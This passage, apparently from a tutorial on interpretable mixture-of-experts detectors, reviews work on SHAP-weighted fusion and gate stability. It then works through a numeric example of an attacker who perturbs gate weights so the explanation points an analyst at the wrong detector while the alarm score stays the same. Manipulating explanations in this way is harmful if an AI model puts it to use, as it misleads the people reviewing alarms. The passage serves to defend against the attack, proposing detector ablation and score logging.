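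A rule based on explanations of the experts can replace the trained gate. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) uses experts made of decision trees and applies TreeSHAP, a standard method that calculates how much each input feature moved an expert's prediction. The rule adds up the sizes of these movements for each expert and gives more weight to experts with larger totals. In the paper's experiments, such explanations were not automatically a reliable basis for weighting, and the results depended strongly on how the rule reduced them to one number per expert. This is understandable, since features can move a wrong prediction as much as a right one.

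Explanations based on a gate can also be unstable. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, show that small random noise in the input can change which experts a language model's gate selects. Training the gate to estimate the uncertainty in its choices made those choices 38% more stable under noise. With an ordinary gate, two inputs that look the same to an analyst might get different explanations.

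Swamy and colleagues, in *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability Through Global Mixture of Experts*, describe a mixture whose experts each handle a topic that the user has chosen. In a study, 56 teachers rated its explanations as more useful and easier to act on than those of other interpretable models. The study doesn't show that security analysts would make better decisions with such explanations, and nobody was trying to deceive the teachers.

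### When the attacker shapes the explanation

An attacker who can change the gate weights can alter the explanation without altering the decision. Suppose the scores from detectors A, B and C stay at 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, but a perturbation changes their weights to about 0.32, 0.00 and 0.68. Their contributions become 0.64, 0.00 and 0.34. The combined score is still 0.98 and the attack probability still 73%, but C now has more than twice A's weight. An analyst who reads the weights would investigate whatever C measures, although A still supplies most of the score.

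This could help an attacker who expects to trigger some alarms. If C detects a common and harmless kind of image corruption, for example, the analyst might dismiss the alarm. Removing detectors one at a time partly guards against this. The attack probability would be 62% without A and 88% without C, so A can still be identified as the source of the alarm. The attacker could also defeat this check by changing the scores.

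The individual scores are also worth keeping when the system raises no alarm. In the earlier attack on the gate, A's contribution nearly disappeared while its score stayed the same. A log of contributions alone would make A look unimportant. Logging the scores too would show that A had produced strong evidence of an attack but the gate had given it almost no weight. If the perturbation had also lowered A's score, neither log would show anything unusual.
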